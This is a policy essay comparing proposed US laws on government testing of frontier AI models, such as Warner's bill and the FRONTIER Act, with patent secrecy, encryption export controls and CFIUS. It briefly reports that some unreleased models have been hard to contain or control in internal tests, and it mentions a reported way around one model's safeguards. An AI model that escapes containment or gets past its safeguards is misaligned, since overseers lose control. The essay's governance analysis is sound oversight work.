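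In the House, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. It would also require developers to give the NSA full access before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The agency would check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, whereas the benchmark in the June executive order covers only cyber ability. On the day of the order, Gottheimer had complained that its voluntary approach "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

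The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, relies on outside auditors, and no official would test a model before release. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, based it on one part of their earlier, broader draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years would hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety plans.

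Developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have to judge whether the company's plan is good enough, while the auditor would check only whether the company followed it. The verifier would report to Commerce and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so that the company could not soften the findings first.

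None of these bills has become law. The FRONTIER Act, numbered H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*), was still waiting in late August for a committee to amend and vote on it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to do this in September, with new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bills also face competition, since members of both chambers have introduced dozens of measures on AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

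Sponsors of stalled bills often try to attach them to the yearly defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June a coalition letter publicised by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) urged Congress to use the 2027 bill to strengthen AI export controls. Its requests covered chips, remote access to computing power and the copying of American models. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead require the Energy Department to test the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill had not moved beyond the Commerce Committee, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

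The table compares Warner's bill with the June order and the three older regimes as they work today.

| | Patent secrecy | Encryption exports | CFIUS | June 2026 order | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Patent application | Export | Foreign investment | Developer's choice | Release |
| Threshold | Classified list of subjects | Published product categories | Judgement on each deal | Classified cyber benchmark | Abilities chosen by a board |
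| Access | Written application | Specifications, some source code | Filings and answers, later site visits | The model, on unpublished terms | Weights and software |
| Time limit | None that binds the agencies | 30 days for products that must wait | Up to 120 days, plus any refiling | Up to 30 days before partners get access | At least 21 days before release |
| Outcome | Secrecy order | Permission or a licence requirement | Clearance, conditions or prohibition | Assessment shared "as appropriate" | Advice |
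| Repeat review | Yearly renewal of orders | Usually none | Monitoring under an agreement | Not stated | Not stated |
| Remedy | Appeal to Commerce, compensation | Appeal within Commerce | Lawsuit over procedure | None published | Seven days to comply |

### Models that never leave the laboratory

A release is a good trigger because everyone can tell when it happens, but a developer can get a lot of value from a model without releasing it, for example by having it write software or help design the next model. Warner's bill applies only when a developer introduces a model into interstate or foreign commerce. Export controls and CFIUS would also miss a model that an American-owned company kept to itself, unless the company gave foreign employees access to controlled technology.

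*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. It says these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. A review that begins at release would miss the models that seem to need it most, and could give developers another reason to keep a strong model in-house. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

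The FRONTIER Act handles this better. Its verifiers must consider the risks of internal use, and developers that meet the lower spending threshold must normally send Commerce a summary of those risks every three months. The duties depend on the size of the company and its training runs, so they apply whether or not it sells the model. Officials would still rely heavily on developers to tell them what is running, because outsiders cannot easily see a new model inside a data centre, whereas an exported router leaves shipping records.

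### Deciding which models count

In the 1990s officials could sort encryption products by key length. The 40-bit limit was based on little analysis, but an engineer could check a product against it in a minute. No comparable number measures what an AI model can do.

The nearest substitute is the amount of computing used in training, which President Biden's 2023 order used. The FRONTIER Act covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. The bill would therefore miss some of the models it seems meant for. It also lets Commerce raise the threshold but not lower it, even though developers are getting more capability from each operation.

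A threshold based on abilities, like the one Warner's board would write, is closer to what officials care about. However, a developer would have to know 21 days before release whether its model meets the threshold. Agreeing on the wording could also take years. Commenting on a different proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still hadn't settled on a definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

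Frontier AI testing could borrow a useful compromise from patent law, which sets a lower standard for examining a private application than for ordering secrecy. The government could require notice from developers above a threshold for training compute, spending or score on a public test. Officials could then examine those developers' models more closely to decide which need a full review. Only a few companies build frontier models, so the first threshold could be low enough to include some harmless ones without overloading officials.

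### Weights, queries or people on site

The simplest form of access is a query interface. Testers send questions to the developer's computers and read the answers, so the weights stay where they are. But the developer could record the questions, which is a problem if the test is classified, and the testers usually cannot retrain the model to see what a thief could do with it.

The NSA could use the weights to run the model on its own classified machines and alter it as an attacker would. Handing them over would also create a second copy for spies to steal. Warner's bill requires the handover but does not say how the NSA must guard the weights, when it must delete them, or whether it may use them for its own operations. Encryption companies took a smaller risk when they sent files to the NSA, because the encryption source code was usually only part of the product.

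A developer can also let evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work in a bank's offices. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information from these groups' work and ask them to delay publication.

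Evaluators on site may be able to examine models that the company never releases, and they can ask engineers why a test went badly. CFIUS has used a similar method for years, with security officers and outside monitors. Its experience shows that such overseers need protection from the company, since the owners of one firm had the independent directors removed. METR and the others work at laboratories that invited them and could presumably ask them to leave.

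The FRONTIER Act would make part of this arrangement compulsory. The largest developers would have to give their verifiers access to unredacted records, systems and staff. Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems. But the bill would also protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, and developers would choose which licensed verifier to hire.

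Resident evaluators seem best suited to most testing, because they can follow a model from training onwards without making another copy of its weights. The government would then need its own copy only for classified tests that it could not run on the developer's premises.

### One release on three timetables

Suppose a developer submits a finished model on Monday 1 March 2027. Under Warner's bill, the developer could release the model to the public on 22 March. Under the June order, officials could have exclusive access to the model until 31 March, when the trusted partners would get it. The order does not specify how much longer the public would have to wait.

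On a CFIUS timetable, the first review would last until 15 April and an investigation until 30 May. With the 15-day extension and the President's 15 days, the decision could come as late as 29 June. If the two sides were still arguing about conditions in May, the developer might withdraw and refile, and the timetable would start again.

Developers now release models faster than any of these timetables would suggest. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on 28 October 2026 and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Those two releases were 21 days apart, so under Warner's bill Google would have had to hand over Neon by the day it launched Carbon. This would have been possible, because officials can review two models at once. But if a developer kept up that pace through a full CFIUS process, the number of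 releases it planned in the meantime would be:

120 ÷ 21 ≈ 5.7

Under the CFIUS timetable, five newer models would be waiting for review before the first one got a decision. Some of them might not be frontier models, but the timetable would still be too slow for ordinary releases.

The 21-day review in Warner's bill need not delay a release by 21 days, since a developer can submit a nearly finished model and continue its own safety tests during the review. But if the developer finds a weakness on day 15 and retrains the model, the bill does not say whether the 21 days start again. Restarting them would give developers a reason to leave late-discovered problems unfixed, while continuing the original count may mean the public gets a model that officials never tested. A short extension to review the changed parts would be a sensible compromise.

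Testers also need enough staff to finish on time. The Institute for Security and Technology made this point about a proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations, under which developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. Developers should still be allowed to release after a missed deadline, because otherwise an understaffed agency could delay a product by falling behind.

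### Advice, conditions or a veto

Warner's bill would require testing but would not require developers to act on the results. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers also produced only advice, and it caused little trouble because the agency rarely asked for changes. A developer about to earn billions from a model has more reason to disregard a warning than a professor did. But if the developer ignores a written warning and someone then uses the model to shut down a hospital, the developer will have a hard time defending itself to customers or a jury.

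Conditions can work well if they have an end point and officials can check whether they have been met. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a filter against a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials could test whether it worked before the model returned. An open-ended promise to prevent misuse would be much harder to supervise. CFIUS already struggles to monitor such promises, even though a phone company's systems, for example, change more slowly than an AI model.

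The FRONTIER Act includes a limited veto. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage. In an urgent case, the Secretary could issue a provisional order without warning. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce would have 30 days after that to decide. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days unless a final order replaced it. Final orders would last 90 days, and Commerce could renew them if it made a new finding each time.

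Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and under these rules a suspension that long could have ended before Commerce had to rule on a hearing request. The developer would at least get a statement of the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, which the June letter did not give Anthropic in any detail.

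The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent much of the informal pressure developers now face. But an official could give another reason, such as military use by China, and argue that the clause did not apply. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the official's real motive.

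Other proposals in Congress would give the government more power or less. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm. A House Science Committee draft (2026) would keep both classified and unclassified evaluations voluntary.

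Compulsory testing that normally ends in advice, backed by a narrow emergency power, seems the best of these combinations. It gives officials information they now lack without making every release wait for their approval. But Warner's minimum fine of $100,000 is probably too small. A company that barely qualified for the FRONTIER Act's top tier would take in about $4.6 million a day, so the fine would be roughly 2 per cent of one day's revenue. Under that Act, defying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

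### Reviewing a product that keeps changing

An encryption product usually needed only one review. If the maker later lengthened the keys, a letter was enough. Officials could accept a letter because the engineers who made the change knew exactly what it did.

Engineers who retrain a model cannot be sure what else it has learned without testing it again. Even a model with unchanged weights can become more dangerous when customers connect it to new tools or someone finds a way around its safeguards. Researchers reported the Fable 5 bypass after government testers had already examined the model's safeguards. A single review before release would not catch bypasses discovered later.

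The FRONTIER Act combines regular reports with reports triggered by events. Besides requiring an assessment every six months, it would give a verifier seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. Commerce could also demand an extra assessment, for example after a serious incident. The event-triggered reports matter more, because a developer working at Google's autumn pace could release eight or nine models between regular assessments.

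The encryption letter could still be a model for small updates. A developer would describe what it had changed and attach results from an agreed set of tests, and officials would repeat some of the tests. Deciding which updates are small would be the hard part. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification", and its examples include releasing weights and offering customers a new way to fine-tune a model. Warner's bill has no equivalent term.

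### Public thresholds and secret tests

Officials could publish which capabilities make a model count as dangerous and keep the test questions secret. A public threshold might be the ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used server software without human help. Developers could run their own tests for that ability without knowing which software the government had chosen for its tests.

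The older regimes suggest that the government can publish what is subject to review while keeping its technical methods secret. BIS publishes its encryption categories, and the NSA can still keep its methods of breaking ciphers secret. The classified list used for patents has survived partly because private inventors receive so few secrecy orders. A classified list would work badly for AI companies that plan every release around the rules.

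The outside members of Warner's board could check that a public threshold matched the classified tests, because they would need top-secret clearances and some would come from AI companies. The board would have to keep minutes and announce its meetings, but the Commerce Secretary could close any session that dealt with classified or proprietary information.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce must apply any relevant testing methods it has published before finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the bill does not require Commerce to publish any methods, this rule gives officials a reason not to. A developer that asked for a hearing would receive all the information on which Commerce had relied, with no exception for classified material, so officials might leave their best evidence out of the case.

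### How far behind are foreign models?

In the 1990s, software companies argued against encryption export controls on the grounds that comparable products were available abroad, but their evidence was mostly brochures. AI developers making the same argument can cite measured results, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights).

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The cyber figure is more relevant to compulsory testing,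 because Raschka's includes many skills that pose no security risk.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found the Chinese models already in use throughout the American economy and attributed their popularity to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. It also said the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the same price. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act, introduced alongside his testing bill, would ban such models from federal systems but would not stop private companies from using them.

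A 21-day review would use up about a quarter of a 90-day lead, and a 120-day review would last a month longer than the lead itself. The real loss is probably smaller. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. If so, delaying an American release would also delay some of the copying.

Foreign availability is a better argument against a long ban than against a short test. The encryption controls were supposed to keep strong products away from foreigners, so every good foreign cipher made the controls less effective. An AI test can succeed even if a Chinese laboratory matches the American model six months later, because hospitals and power companies can learn from the results what open-weight models will soon be able to do and have time to repair their software. Officials can test open-weight models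 such as Kimi without anyone's permission, but only after their public release.

The FRONTIER Act excludes dangerous information that people can already find in much the same form, with the unusual condition that the other source can't itself be an AI model of this general kind. A developer could cite a textbook, for example, but not another model such as Kimi. This would have weakened Anthropic's defence in June that other models could find the same flaws. The condition makes sense for a law meant to cover every American developer, since otherwise each could excuse its model by pointing to somebody else's. But it also means that Commerce could shut down an American model while an equally capable Chinese one remained free to download.

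### Speed, politics and the NSA

The older regimes were slow even when their rules called for quick reviews. A testing law could avoid the worst delays by starting the review period on the day officials get access to the model, giving them no power to pause it, and letting the developer release the model if the review runs late. Some models would then be released before testing is finished. Critics who think even three weeks is too long have a weaker case, because a developer that tests its own model properly needs some time before release anyway.

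Political misuse is harder to prevent. The U.S. Steel agreement shows how a president can use a security review to obtain things that have little to do with security. An AI company has more to offer a president than a steelmaker does, such as changing how its model answers questions about an election. Testing rules should therefore exclude a model's opinions from review.

The FRONTIER Act adds some protection by requiring written reasons, publication of final orders and notice to Congress within three days. However, it leaves the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, a cabinet member who would also appoint the official in charge of AI security. A board drawn from several agencies, as in Warner's bill, would be harder for one politician to direct, although that board only sets standards and advises. The current arrangement offers less protection than either bill because officials can pressure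 a developer without publishing any rules.

The NSA has a conflict of interest that would exist under any president. It protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both jobs. The agency might delay telling a software maker about a flaw it wanted to exploit abroad. Its record on DES, the 1970s cipher standard, is mixed, since it encouraged a shorter key but apparently strengthened other parts of the design.

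The NSA's expertise is a good reason to involve it, since few other officials know as much about real cyberattacks. Warner's bill also gives infrastructure operators a way to test unreleased models against their own systems, so the NSA would not be the only one to learn what a model could do. But the NSA would still hold the weights. CAISI could hold them instead and invite NSA specialists to run particular tests. If Congress prefers the NSA, it should at least forbid the agency to use submitted models in its own operations, set a date for deleting them, and require everyone with access to sign a record, as the law already does for sensitive patent applications.
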